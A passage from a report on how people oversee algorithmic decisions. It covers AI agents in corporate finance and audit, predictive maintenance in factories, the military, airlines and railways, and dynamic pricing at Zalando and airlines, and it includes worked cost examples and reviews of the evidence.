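Agents are less widely used than forecasting models. In a Deloitte survey reported by Allwork.Space (2025), 14% of finance leaders already using AI had fully integrated agents into the finance function. The companies Deloitte interviewed in 2026 mostly describe agents that prepare reports. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built one to replace a manual process for reporting to executives and hired two specialists in organisational change to get staff to use it. EQB, a Canadian financial company, tested an agent that reproduced an important quarterly report in about ten minutes instead of three days.

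EQB's agent achieved "91% accuracy in results". Deloitte doesn't define accuracy, but if it means that 9% of the figures were wrong, a report with 200 figures would contain 18 errors, and finding them could take up much of the time saved. EQB ran the test in a controlled setting under human supervision, which suits a system at that level of accuracy.

*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) is the best-known field study of accountants using AI. Working with a firm that sells AI-based accounting software, Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies. CFO Brew (2025) reports that accountants using generative AI supported 55% more clients a week, moved 8.5% of their time from routine tasks to more demanding ones, and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner.

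These figures compare accountants who used AI with accountants who didn't. The users may already have been faster or better organised, so the software may not explain the whole difference. CFO Brew also notes no significant difference in the number of unique clients, which suggests that the accountants dealt with the same clients more often rather than taking on more. The companies were small, and bookkeeping involves much less guesswork about the future than forecasting.

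The software Choi and Xie studied showed how confident it was in each entry. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business summary of their research, senior accountants stepped in when that confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept entries the software had flagged as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants also sometimes made too little use of the software's suggestions. Passing doubtful cases to a person therefore helps only if that person knows enough to resolve them. Companies that leave the checking to their most junior staff because it looks like routine work may lose much of the benefit.

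AI can also make people's own forecasts worse by giving them too much to read. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) reports that financial analysts who forecast companies' results from outside became less accurate on average after the data provider FactSet added an AI tool to its service. The decline was mainly among analysts with heavy workloads, and a random forest given the same kinds of information did not get worse. The study attributes the decline to AI producing information faster than busy analysts could check and combine it. The study had no records of who used the tool, so it inferred exposure from citations of FactSet in analysts' reports, and company finance teams may work differently. Still, a finance department that gives its planners an AI research tool without reducing their workload could easily have the same problem.

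Agents still perform unevenly on work that has to be exactly right. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested them on workpapers, the documents in which auditors record their checks of a company's accounts. On average, agents fully passed 68% of the workpapers on accounts payable, the money a company owes its suppliers, but only 4% of those on accounts receivable, the money customers owe it. A person would need an estimated six to ten hours for an accounts receivable workpaper, while the typical agent took 12 minutes. Having a model review and correct completed workpapers raised the average score for every model tested, but made some individual workpapers worse.

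### What people still sign

However a company produces its forecast, people sign three kinds of document that depend on it. The board approves the annual budget, and executives issue guidance, the range of revenue or profit they tell investors to expect. At companies listed in the United States, the chief executive and CFO also certify the accounts.

The law constrains the budget least. A board can accept the machine's forecast and still approve a budget based on different figures, because it wants to invest ahead of sales or keep cash in reserve. The board is then choosing the goal, a choice that people keep in all four set-ups for pricing the winter coat.

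Guidance carries more legal risk. American law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if they label them as forecasts and warn investors about specific risks. Executives can also argue that they did not know the statement was false. A machine baseline could complicate that defence. If the model predicted £90 million and the CFO told investors to expect £100 million, the company has a dated record of the lower number, and the CFO will want an equally good record of why she rejected it. Executives might respond by writing down better reasons for their overrides, or by accepting forecasts they have good reason to doubt. The technology multinational in FM magazine's account said its system had made it more confident in the ranges it published.

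The certification of accounts is the strictest of the three. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the CEO and CFO must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls. Management also assesses the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. The Act makes no exception for errors that began in software. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

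Some figures in a company's accounts depend on forecasts. When a company buys another for more than the value of its identifiable assets, it records the difference as goodwill, and it must write the goodwill down if the acquired business no longer looks likely to earn enough to support it. A forecast that is too high can therefore delay the write-down. If a model supplies that forecast, the company needs controls over the input data, changes to the model and any adjustments people make afterwards. A manager's signature is not enough by itself, because auditors ask whether her review was precise enough to catch a material error and want evidence of what she checked. Each year, auditors therefore have to apply something close to the distinction between formal and real authority.

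KPMG reports that only 42% of companies are "strongly" ready to produce audit evidence about their use of AI, and calls this a gap. KPMG sells services to close such gaps, and its notes show that 829 of the 1,013 respondents (82%) agreed to some extent that they could produce the evidence. It also reports that 33% of companies able to produce it saw a significant reduction in errors, compared with 6% of a comparison group. That group had only 66 companies, so the 6% is about four companies. More worrying, only 29% formally track where AI adoption fails, and a company that keeps no record of failures will struggle to show that its controls work. According to the summary of Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded cost limits.

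Banks have worked under more specific expectations, because a faulty model can lead them to lend too much or hold too little capital. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another American regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance asking banks to keep a list of their models, document how each one works and compare its predictions with what happened. They also asked that each model be tested by people who had not built it and who had enough knowledge and standing in the bank to get it changed. Since 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected a bank to make a senior manager responsible for the risks of its models if it uses its own models to calculate capital requirements.

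Under expectations like these, an independent reviewer would probably have asked why Microsoft's random forest did so much worse than the simpler model in the two regions, even though the worldwide total looked good. A manufacturer or retailer has no comparable duty to test a model it uses only for internal planning. But it gets the actual revenue figure every quarter, and can compare that with both the machine's forecast and the one its managers signed if it has kept the two separately.

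## Predictive maintenance of equipment

A factory can repair a pump after it breaks, or replace the bearings every January whether they are worn or not. Waiting for a breakdown risks a sudden stop in production, while replacing bearings on a fixed schedule wastes parts and labour on pumps that do not need them. Predictive maintenance is meant to avoid both problems by timing each repair to the machine's condition, though its predictions are harder to check than a revenue forecast.

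BCG's scheme puts predictive maintenance among the decisions that AI should make and people should carry out. In most of the programmes with public evidence, people have more say in the decisions than the scheme suggests.

### From sensor reading to repair

Suppose a sensor on a pump measures vibration every minute. The software first looks for anomalies, meaning readings that differ from the pump's normal behaviour. A simple system raises an alarm when vibration passes a fixed level. A better one adjusts that level for speed, load and temperature, because a healthy pump vibrates more when it is working hard.

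An anomaly shows that something has changed but not how long the pump will last, so the software also estimates remaining useful life, the time until a part can no longer do its job. If vibration is at 4.5 millimetres per second and rising by 0.5 a week, and engineers consider 7 the safe limit, a straight-line projection reaches that limit in five weeks. If the true rise could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 a week, the estimate becomes about three to six weeks. Other methods use equations for how cracks grow, or compare the pump with similar ones that ran until they failed. Well-maintained fleets have few records of such failures, since staff replace most parts before they fail.

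The data also have to arrive in time. Three Boeing engineers, Sindewald, Latini and Rice, explain in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* that full recordings of a flight typically take one or two days to transmit and process, while a much smaller set of readings sent by satellite allows an alert during the flight. A two-day delay is too long for a part with five hours left, though it hardly matters for one with five weeks left.

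Engineers set the level of estimated risk at which the software raises an alarm, and the software then ranks the alarms. *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations* (2022) describes a system that emails experts a daily list of computers likely to malfunction, in order of probability, and lets them choose how many to look at. Ranking by probability alone can put jobs in the wrong order because it ignores the size of the loss. A machine with a 40% chance of a $5,000 breakdown has an expected loss of $2,000, while one with a 10% chance of a $200,000 breakdown has an expected loss of $20,000. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) lists severity among the things maintenance staff need to know before they can act on a prediction.

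The next step is the work order, which commits a technician, parts and time to the job. The software can issue it automatically, or a planner can accept each alert first, in which case the system only makes recommendations, however sophisticated its predictions. Veerappan (2026), in *From Sensor Alert To Work Order*, argues that automatic work orders help prevent downtime because many manufacturers collect predictive data without acting on them. Maldeniya (2026), in *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems*, advises manufacturers to check recommendations against practical constraints and keep people in charge of critical decisions. Both articles appeared in the trade magazine Automation World. A company could follow both by automating orders for cheap inspections and having a planner approve anything that stops production.

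A technician then inspects the machine and repairs it if necessary. Some inspections can be done remotely. *Predictive Maintenance Tool for Non-Intrusive Inspection Systems* (2021) describes a system for X-ray cargo and baggage scanners in which service specialists and physicists review the alerts at a monitoring centre. In one case, they diagnosed a machine without travelling to it.

Finally, the technician records what she found, and engineers use the record to improve the model, but this feedback is imperfect. Most machines that the software doesn't flag aren't inspected, so the records include few of the faults it misses until something breaks. In the workstation system, the experts' decisions go back into the training data, so if the experts wrongly dismiss a certain kind of alarm, the model could learn to stop raising it.

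| Step | What software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detect anomalies | Runs unattended | Engineers choose the sensors and define normal behaviour |
| Estimate remaining life | Runs unattended | Engineers test the estimates against past failures |
| Set the alarm threshold | Applies it to every reading | Engineers and managers choose it |
| Rank the jobs | Proposes an order | A planner fits the jobs around production, staff and parts |
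| Raise the work order | Issues it automatically in some systems | A planner accepts it in others |
| Inspect | Sometimes allows remote diagnosis | A technician or engineer judges whether there is a fault |
| Repair | Suggests likely fixes | A technician does the work; on aircraft, authorised staff certify it |
| Feed back the finding | Retrains on the new records | The technician writes the record; an engineer approves the new model |

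### Releasing an aircraft to service

The clearest legal requirement for a human decision applies after an aircraft is repaired. Under European rules, authorised certifying staff must issue a certificate of release to service before the aircraft flies again. They may do so only after verifying that the maintenance organisation did the ordered work properly, and only if they know of no fault that endangers flight safety. American airlines need an equivalent release or logbook entry, signed by an authorised mechanic or repairman who holds a federal certificate. Someone who did not do the work must also inspect the jobs that could cause the most danger if done badly.

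The release is level 5 on the ten-point scale of automation. The required signature is a stronger check than most approvals inside companies because the signatory can lose her licence and can look at the valve herself, rather than choosing between options framed by the software.

The mechanic's signature covers the repair but not the prediction that led to it. If software flags a valve, opens the work order and reserves the part, the mechanic certifies that the new valve is correctly installed, but not that the old one needed replacing. If the software misses a failing valve, there is no repair and therefore no release to sign. The legal requirement for a signature thus guards against bad repairs but not against missed alarms. The airline may still find the fault during a scheduled inspection, or the crew may notice it in flight.

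Regulators can also let monitoring data determine when some maintenance is due. Boeing's *Airplane Health Management*, a web page for the company's monitoring service, advertises the service as the only predictive maintenance product approved for performing scheduled maintenance according to an aircraft's actual condition. A regulator that approves such a scheme oversees a whole class of decisions in advance, and a mechanic still has to certify each job. In *AI Takes Flight*, a talk for the airline association IATA, Macaulay likewise says the benefits of predictive maintenance are "subject to appropriate technical assurance".

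### The price of a false alarm

A hypothetical company is setting the alarm threshold for 1,000 machines, 20 of which will fail this month. At one threshold, its model flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. That makes 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of the alarms are right. Most are false despite the low error rate because healthy machines outnumber failing ones by 49 to one.

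An inspection costs $500 and finds any fault. A planned repair costs $4,000 and a breakdown costs $20,000. If p is the chance that a machine will fail this month, the average cost of inspecting it is

500 + 4,000p,

and the average cost of leaving it alone is 20,000p. Inspection is cheaper when p is above 500/16,000, or about 3%. The average alarm, at 27%, is far above that level.

Acting on all 67 alarms costs the company $145,500, including the cost of two breakdowns the model missed. Waiting for the 20 failing machines to break would cost $400,000. Inspecting every machine would cost even more, $580,000, because the average machine has only a 2% chance of failing. The model therefore saves at least $254,500 compared with either alternative, even though most of its alarms are false.

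The company should judge a lower threshold by the alarms it adds, because the average across all alarms can hide a bad choice. Suppose lowering the threshold would catch 19 of the 20 failures instead of 18, but wrongly flag 98 healthy machines instead of 49. The company would spend $25,000 on 50 more inspections to prevent one more breakdown, which would save $16,000. About 16% of all alarms would still be right, well above the 3% needed to break even, but only 2% of the added alarms would be.

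The same system looks much less successful to the technicians, who find no fault on nearly three in four visits. A technician who handles five alarms has about a one-in-five chance of finding no fault at all, and might naturally conclude that the software doesn't work. If technicians then ignore a third of the alarms at random, the company loses about $85,000 a month, a third of what the model was saving.

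If a planner screens the alarms at her desk before any inspection, she saves $500 for each false alarm she dismisses and loses $15,500 for each true one. Screening therefore saves money only if she is right in more than 31 of every 32 dismissals. Even a perfect planner could save only $24,500, the cost of the 49 wasted inspections. At these prices, she would do better to schedule inspections well than to guess which machines are healthy.

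The conclusion changes if inspections are expensive. If an inspection cost $5,000, perhaps because the machine had to stop for a day, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure exceeded 31%. The average alarm would no longer be worth acting on, and a planner who could screen out false alarms would be very useful. The value of human review therefore depends heavily on the cost of an inspection.

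### Evidence from American factories

*The Power of Prediction* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran, 2021) is the largest study of prediction in factories. The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau on a compulsory survey of more than 30,000 manufacturing plants. Plants reported how often they relied on predictive analytics in 2015 and, from memory, in 2010. Among those with complete data for both years, 73% used predictive analytics in 2010 and 80% in 2015, mostly only yearly or monthly.

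Plants that used predictive analytics had about 2.9% higher sales than plants in the same industry with the same capital, labour, materials and energy. Accounting also for computer equipment, workers' education, the design of the production process and the quality of management reduced the difference to about 1.5%, or $464,000 a year for the average plant. This suggests that other differences between plants that use analytics and plants that don't explain much of the 2.9%.

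Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried in two ways to establish that analytics caused the remaining difference. They first compared plants' performance over time. Plants that adopted analytics between 2010 and 2015 performed no differently from non-adopters until 2013, pulled ahead by 2014, and had caught up with the early adopters by 2016. This counts against the possibility that plants adopted it because they were already doing well.

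They also used government rules to estimate how prediction affects sales. About a quarter of plants said that regulators influenced which data they collected, for example by requiring them to monitor emissions. These plants had more data for making predictions, for reasons unrelated to how much they expected to profit from prediction. By this method, each step up in frequency, such as from yearly to monthly use, raised sales by about 5%, compared with 0.9% in the direct comparison. The researchers suggest that survey errors hid part of the effect in the direct comparison, or that plants less skilled with data gained the most from the regulators' influence. The required data may also have helped plants in ways unrelated to prediction, which would make 5% too high, so the smaller estimates are safer to rely on.

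Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no gain at plants that had neither a large stock of computer equipment, nor a well-educated workforce, nor a production process designed for steady flow. Steady-flow plants tend to have more sensors and lose more money when a machine stops, so predictive maintenance should be most profitable there. But the survey question's examples were demand, production and human resources, not maintenance. The question also didn't cover whether people had to approve the models' recommendations. The study is good evidence that prediction can make factories more productive, but only indirect evidence about maintenance or human oversight.

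### The American military's missing measurements

Evidence about maintenance itself is much weaker, even from the US Department of Defense, which spends about $90 billion a year on it. The department told the armed services in 2002 to start using predictive maintenance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed their progress in *Military Readiness* (2022). None of the services regularly replaced parts because of a forecast, though most had sensors on at least some aircraft and several were running trials on ships or vehicles.

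The services reported large benefits from this limited use. The Army said it had avoided four serious aircraft accidents and that sensors on an Apache helicopter had detected a gearbox fault that might have caused a failure within hours. The Marine Corps reported 32% less downtime for its amphibious vehicles after 18 months. The Navy reported about 80% fewer incidents in which aircrew had problems such as lack of oxygen after it began using a predictive system for its F/A-18 jets in 2019.

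These figures come from the services themselves, and most are before-and-after comparisons or estimates of avoided costs. The Navy started its programme because the incidents had risen from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017. The 80% would also include the effect of any other remedy it tried at the same time. The savings are even harder to interpret. The Army credited predictive maintenance with avoiding $24 million in costs on Chinook helicopters and $215 million on Black Hawks, even though predictive maintenance freed slightly more maintenance hours on the Chinooks. The Air Force counted $1.2 million in savings from avoiding 84 hours of unscheduled work on cargo aircraft. That is more than $14,000 an hour, so the figure must include much more than labour.

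GAO found that only the Navy had developed specific measures of whether predictive maintenance worked, and the Navy had used them only in trials. It tracked how much of its maintenance was predictive, preventive or a response to a breakdown. For example, it aimed to reduce the share of breakdown repairs on F/A-18s from 40% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. But that share would also fall if crews made many unnecessary predictive repairs, even if just as many aircraft broke down. The number of breakdowns per flight hour would be a better measure because unnecessary repairs would be less likely to reduce it.

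By January 2026, the military services had carried out nine of GAO's 16 recommendations, mainly by putting someone in charge and writing plans. Six of the seven remaining recommendations concern metrics or monitoring. The Navy has made the most progress. In 2025 it began requiring annual reports on predictive maintenance, and it has built a dashboard for the results.

Predictions also failed to change maintenance because of a shortage of parts. The Air Force chose components of its KC-135 tankers for predictive maintenance partly because it had enough replacements, but after three years it had run out. Supply rules added to the problem. Units normally had to hand in a broken part to receive a new one, so they couldn't get a replacement for a part that was predicted to fail but still worked. The Air Force and Navy arranged exceptions for their trials. A firm that automates its work orders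 without changing its stock rules could easily have the same problem.

### Airlines

Airlines have used predictive maintenance for longer, but most of their published results come from companies selling it. Lufthansa Technik, which maintains aircraft for many airlines, claims that A320 customers using its software to monitor the system that draws hot air from an engine had 50% fewer grounded aircraft and a 30% lower rate of engine removals, according to Aviation Week's *Predictive Maintenance’s Promise, Part 1*. Aviation Week's *Lufthansa Technik Debuts Aviatar’s First AI Tool* reports that more than 20 airlines use the company's newer tool for examining repeated defects, and its product lead says the tool significantly reduces maintenance controllers' workload. Boeing advertises 44 million monitored flights, which is evidence of wide use but not of how many failures the alerts prevented.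 Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* describes a newer deployment at Aer Lingus, which is introducing AI into maintenance planning.

One airline told GAO that more than 95% of its predictive alerts were valid. Comparing this figure with the 27% in the invented example doesn't show which system is more useful, because neither figure measures the share of failures caught. An airline can make almost every alert valid by raising the threshold until only the obvious cases remain, but it may then miss many failures. A high threshold may still be sensible, because taking an airliner out of service to inspect a healthy part is expensive.

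### Railways

American railways are a good public example of a dispute over how much human inspection machines should replace. Federal rules require the largest freight railways to inspect track visually, in many places twice a week. Trains can also carry instruments that measure the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails, far more often than a person can. These instruments are good at finding rails that have moved, but inspectors also look for problems that geometry doesn't reveal directly, such as loose bolts or blocked drainage.

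Railways ran five test programmes with different inspection frequencies. According to its decision letter (FRA, 2025), the Federal Railroad Administration allowed the freight railway BNSF to expand its programme in 2021 but refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022. The industry's association later asked for permission to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month and to take up to 72 hours to deal with defects that existing rules require railways to address immediately. Larsen and Titus (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, urged the government to reject the request.

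In December 2025, the regulator granted part of the request. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) presents the five-year waiver as a way to "complement" visual inspection and collect data. The waiver also allows fewer visual inspections, under at least 12 conditions listed by Railway Age. Because the reduction is uniform, the results should be easier to compare than those of the earlier programmes, which used different inspection frequencies. But the railways will increase automated inspection and reduce human inspection at the same time, so if defects rise or fall, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

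The two requests should also be considered separately. A railway could have good evidence that instruments find geometry defects earlier than inspectors do, but that evidence would not show whether it is safe to leave a known defect for three days.

The MTA (2025), which runs New York's subway, announced a pilot with Google that fits trains with sensors and uses AI to analyse the readings. Inspectors visited the places the system flagged to confirm whether there was a defect. The system found 92% of the defect locations that inspectors had found, according to Engadget's *MTA strapped Google Pixels to subway cars to spot track defects*.

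This figure is more informative than a vendor's estimate of savings because it compares the software with people doing the same job. It doesn't show how many healthy stretches of track the system flagged, or how many defects both the system and the inspectors missed. If inspectors stopped walking the track and relied on the alerts, they might find some defects they now overlook, but they would miss 8% of those they now find, and whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous those defects are.

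### When technicians reject an alert

The Navy held its first shipboard demonstration of predictive maintenance on the destroyer USS Mason. Officials told GAO that the crew did not act on the alerts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. For a second demonstration on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on the alerts more often.

The crew's reluctance to trust the computer was partly justified. It kept them from doing work based on faulty predictions, which is one purpose of human oversight, but it may also have led them to ignore some good alerts. GAO gives no figures for how often they acted on alerts in either demonstration, and the Navy changed the algorithms and the coaching together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

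Officials from all four services described other reasons for ignoring alerts. Overworked staff hesitate to repair equipment that still works while broken equipment is waiting. At one base, maintainers said that recording predictive work separately took time away from more urgent jobs. The services also base staffing levels partly on maintenance hours, so a unit that saves hours may lose people. After an Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year by adjusting its maintenance schedules, the Army had to exempt it from staff cuts.

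Sindewald and colleagues, who help manage thousands of aircraft alerts at Boeing, use rejections to evaluate the alerts. They measure how often airlines act on each one, allowing time for customers to get used to it. If airlines often reject an alert or let it expire, the engineers examine it more closely, including how many of its warnings were right and how many failures it caught. They also consider other reasons for rejection, such as a shortage of parts. They note that an alert may be valuable to an engineer planning next month's work but nearly useless to a controller who has to get today's flights out.

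An airline can have a good reason to ignore a correct algorithm. In one case, Boeing built an alert for a valve on the 737 MAX whose seal tended to tear. The supplier then redesigned the valve, which made the alert obsolete on aircraft with the new part. Boeing has been switching off the alert for airlines that report making the change, but this has taken years. Until an airline reports the change, only its mechanics know which valve is on an aircraft, and they should reject the alert if it is the new one.

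However, Boeing's method can miss bad alerts, because it treats an alert as good if airlines usually accept it and may not check it more closely. If mechanics routinely replace the part without testing it, even an alert that is mostly wrong would look successful. Sindewald and colleagues promise measured results in future work. Until then, acceptance rates can show only how alerts fit into an airline's routine.

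Companies are trying to reduce the number of alerts that people have to reject. Boeing says it has adjusted the logic and frequency of its alerts to suit customers and reduce clutter. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reports that repair companies are changing their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. In the invented example, fewer alerts would help only if the company removed those with less than a 3% chance of being right. Removing more would please the technicians but let more machines break. Telling technicians in advance that three in four visits will find nothing, and explaining why the fourth saves enough money to cover all four, might preserve their trust at less cost than removing those alerts.

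### Why human review is hard to test

None of these studies and programmes randomly assigned some alerts to human review and others straight to a work order. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether reviewers improve the software's decisions or only delay them. Automation bias, for example, could lead reviewers to approve alerts they should have questioned.

A trial takes a long time when failures are rare. In the invented example, acting on every alarm leaves two breakdowns a month among 1,000 machines. If reviewers wrongly dismissed one true alarm in ten, there would be 3.8. The company would need about 14,000 machine-months in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. With 1,000 machines split between the two groups, that would take more than two years. If failures were ten times rarer, as they might be for a well-designed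 part, the trial would take more than 23 years, and engineers would replace both the machines and the model long before it ended.

When a technician replaces a worn bearing after an alarm, the company can't tell whether the alarm was right, because the bearing might have failed within days or lasted another year. If she dismisses the alarm and nothing happens, the alarm seems to have been wrong, although the fault may still be developing. Simply comparing accepted alarms with rejected ones can mislead, because technicians had already judged those cases to be different.

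Engineers can partly solve this problem by dismantling removed parts and measuring the wear, which Boeing says it does for some components. They can also inspect a random sample of unflagged machines to estimate how many faults the software misses. Neither method requires leaving a dangerous fault unrepaired. But wear only roughly indicates when a part would have failed, and these checks test the software more directly than they test the reviewer.

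A full trial is most feasible where failures are common, inexpensive and harmless. Computer workstations would suit such a trial. A company could send a random half of the alerts to its experts and act on the rest automatically, then compare breakdowns, hours of work and complaints from staff whose computers it took away unnecessarily between the two groups.

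## Dynamic pricing by algorithm

Dynamic pricing means changing prices often in response to demand, stock, time or competitors' prices. Pricing software is easier to test than maintenance software because a shop that cuts the price of a coat on Monday can see by the weekend how many it sold. Dynamic pricing differs from personalised pricing, which uses data about a customer to set that customer's price. A coat's price can change every week and still be the same for everyone who looks at it on a given day.

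### How Zalando sets a discount

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the fullest public accounts of automated pricing. It describes pricing at Zalando, an online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers in 25 European countries. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, so they knew the system well, but the account is largely the company's own.

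Every product starts at full price. Later, an algorithm begins choosing a discount for it, between 0% and 70%. Each week, a forecasting program predicts how many units of each product will sell in each country at each of 15 discount levels. These forecasts are difficult because most products sell very little in any week, and fashions change before the company has collected much data.

A second program, the optimiser, uses the forecasts and available stock to choose one discount for each product in each country. It searches for the most profitable combination that meets a revenue target.

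The optimiser also has to stay within guardrails, including a maximum discount and a maximum price change from one week to the next. Any system that picks the best of many forecasts is prone to picking one that is too optimistic, and these limits guard against that. For example, a model trained only on a coat's sales at 10% or 20% off has little basis for predicting sales at 60% off. If it greatly overestimates those sales, the optimiser will choose 60% because of the error.

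Category managers, who each look after part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, then review the algorithm's prices and can propose different ones, usually once a week. They know about trends that are hard to put into data, such as a colour going out of fashion, and can clear the affected stock early by making its discount deeper. Deeper discounts are the only change they can make, so a manager who hears that a magazine is about to feature a coat can't use this process to raise its price.

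Category managers also propose the same discount for every country, which saves them a lot of work. If the algorithm has chosen no discount in Finland and 30% in Italy, a manager who wants 40% in Italy has to propose 40% in Finland too.

Pricing managers in each country then approve or reject the proposals in whole batches, which can contain thousands of products. If a batch has 2,000 sensible discounts and 50 bad ones, the manager has to accept or reject all 2,050. Managers check whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's business limits, and don't look at individual prices. Their approval can stop a country from discounting too much, but it is not designed to catch a wrong price for a single product.

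Zalando's system posts prices by default, so it is machine-led execution in the strict sense. During the period that Huelden and colleagues studied, managers changed about 7% of daily prices, and the products affected brought in 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. These products therefore earned less than half as much profit per euro of revenue as the rest. Managers may have chosen products that were already selling badly, so the difference doesn't show that their changes were mistakes. The company ran two field experiments, discussed in a later section, to find out whether they were.

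### Who decides the price of a coat

Suppose a coat costs the retailer €40 and has a list price of €100. The forecasting program predicts next week's sales at three discounts:

| Discount | Price | Coats sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €100 | 10 | €1,000 | €600 |
| 20% | €80 | 18 | €1,440 | €720 |
| 40% | €60 | 30 | €1,800 | €600 |

If profit is the only goal, the optimiser selects a 20% discount. If the coat must also bring in at least €1,700 in revenue, only the 40% discount meets the requirement, and the retailer gives up €120 of profit for €360 of extra revenue. A company might want this to clear space for new stock or win customers from a rival.

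Now suppose a guardrail limits changes in the discount to ten percentage points a week. A coat at full price would reach 20% off in the second week and 40% off in the fourth, by which time the weather may have changed. The guardrail also makes the revenue target impossible to meet in the first week. At €90, the retailer would have to sell 19 coats to bring in €1,700, which is more than it expects to sell even at €80. Someone has to decide in advance whether the target or the guardrail takes priority.

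Stock can matter as much as either. With only 20 coats left, a 40% discount would bring in €1,200 in revenue and €400 in profit, both lower than with a 20% discount.

Zalando's optimiser works on its whole range, so a revenue target need not apply to each coat separately. The optimiser can look for the products on which extra revenue costs the least profit. In effect, it chooses the discounts that maximise

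profit + λ × revenue,

where λ is the profit the company is willing to give up for one more euro of revenue. For the coat, moving from 20% to 40% costs €120 and brings in €360, or 33 cents of profit per extra euro. The optimiser will make that change only if λ is above one-third. If it can get enough extra revenue from boots at a cost of 20 cents per euro, the coat stays at €80.

The people who set the revenue target and the limits largely determine prices. Those who set the target don't choose λ directly, but a higher target raises it, and thousands of prices can then fall in the same week without anyone choosing them individually. A director who raises the target by a few per cent may well influence prices more than a category manager who changes hundreds by hand.

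### How airlines sell the same seat at several fares

The most profitable price for the coat differs from the one that brings in the most revenue because each coat costs the seller €40. By contrast, an extra passenger on a scheduled flight costs an airline very little. Strauss and Frische explain in *Operational Research* (2023) that in such industries, including hotels and car rental, the price that brings in the most revenue is usually also the most profitable. The problem for airlines is instead that the number of seats is more or less fixed and an empty seat is worthless after take-off.

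Traditional airline software sets prices indirectly. It divides a limited number of seats among existing fare classes, according to *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026). A fare class is a price with conditions attached, such as booking 14 days ahead. Passengers usually buy the cheapest class that is still open. When that class closes, the price they see jumps to the next fare, even though the airline hasn't changed any fares.

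Littlewood's rule, described earlier, sets how many seats to keep for passengers who will pay the higher of two fares. EMSR-b, a common extension, handles more than two fares by averaging all the higher ones. Suppose an airline sells tickets at $100, $200 and $300, and expects 20 passengers to book later at $200 and ten at $300. Those 30 passengers would pay an average of about $233. The software keeps a seat back from the $100 class as long as the chance of selling it later is above 100/233, or 43%. If the number of later passengers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for random arrivals, with a mean of 30, the software keeps back 31 seats. On a plane with 100 seats, it offers the other 69 at $100.

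The calculation uses the route and plane size chosen by network planners, the fares set by the pricing department, and the demand forecasts made by the revenue management department. Using job advertisements, Hortaçsu and colleagues found the same separation between pricing and revenue management at all major airlines and at hotel, cruise and car-rental companies.

Airline revenue management and pricing departments still rely heavily on people. ATPCO, the company through which airlines publish their fares, counts overriding forecasts as part of a revenue management analyst's work. *Machine Learning based Framework for Robust Price-Sensitivity Estimation* (2022) reports that the rules airlines use to adjust fares often depend largely on the experience of analysts and managers. Constantin (2026), in *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes*, gives the example of a rule that raises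 fares by 20% once a flight is a quarter full.

### What happens between the departments

Hortaçsu and colleagues studied a large American airline using data on nearly 300,000 flights over two years and the code of its pricing algorithm. The code had hardly changed in 25 years. The algorithm treats each flight as if passengers had no alternative, ignoring rival airlines and the airline's own other departures. It also assumes that all later passengers will come to book at the same time, although it runs again every day.

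These simplifications make the calculation manageable, but they also let one department cancel out or amplify another's decision. If a competitor starts selling seats at $50, the pricing department can add a $50 fare to the list, but the algorithm will offer seats at that fare only if the forecast leaves enough to spare. If the pricing department adds a fuel surcharge just as revenue management raises its forecasts for a busy season, fares will tend to rise by more than either department intended.

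A more common problem is that fares are too low. When a flight has plenty of empty seats, the algorithm offers the lowest fare on the list, even if a higher one would earn more. The revenue management department estimated that this lowest fare was too low in 98% of cases, meaning that the airline would have gained more by charging extra than it would have lost from customers who chose not to buy. This is why the department's analysts inflate their forecasts, as described earlier.

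The three-fare example shows why this works. If the analysts raise the forecast of later passengers by 15%, from 30 to 34.5, the software holds back 35 seats instead of 31. Four fewer passengers can buy a $100 ticket, even though nobody has changed a fare or expects more people to fly. At the real airline, forecasts were nearly 25% too high about three months before departure and 8% too high in the final days. The department estimated that 38% of flights still sold at fares that were too low.

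Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated what would happen if the pricing department deleted the low fares, and found that revenue would fall by 5%. Leisure travellers' benefit, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid, would fall by 40%. Deleting the fares would do harm because the estimates that made them look too low were inaccurate. Correcting only the forecasts would also cost the airline money. An auditor who examined only one department could easily have recommended a change that made things worse.

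The researchers also simulated an airline that priced its flights as a single unit, with better forecasts and an algorithm that planned ahead. Compared with the existing system:

- revenue was 14% higher;
- leisure travellers were 8% better off, because early fares were lower;
- business travellers were 23% worse off, because late fares were higher;
- the total benefit to passengers and the airline was 6% lower.

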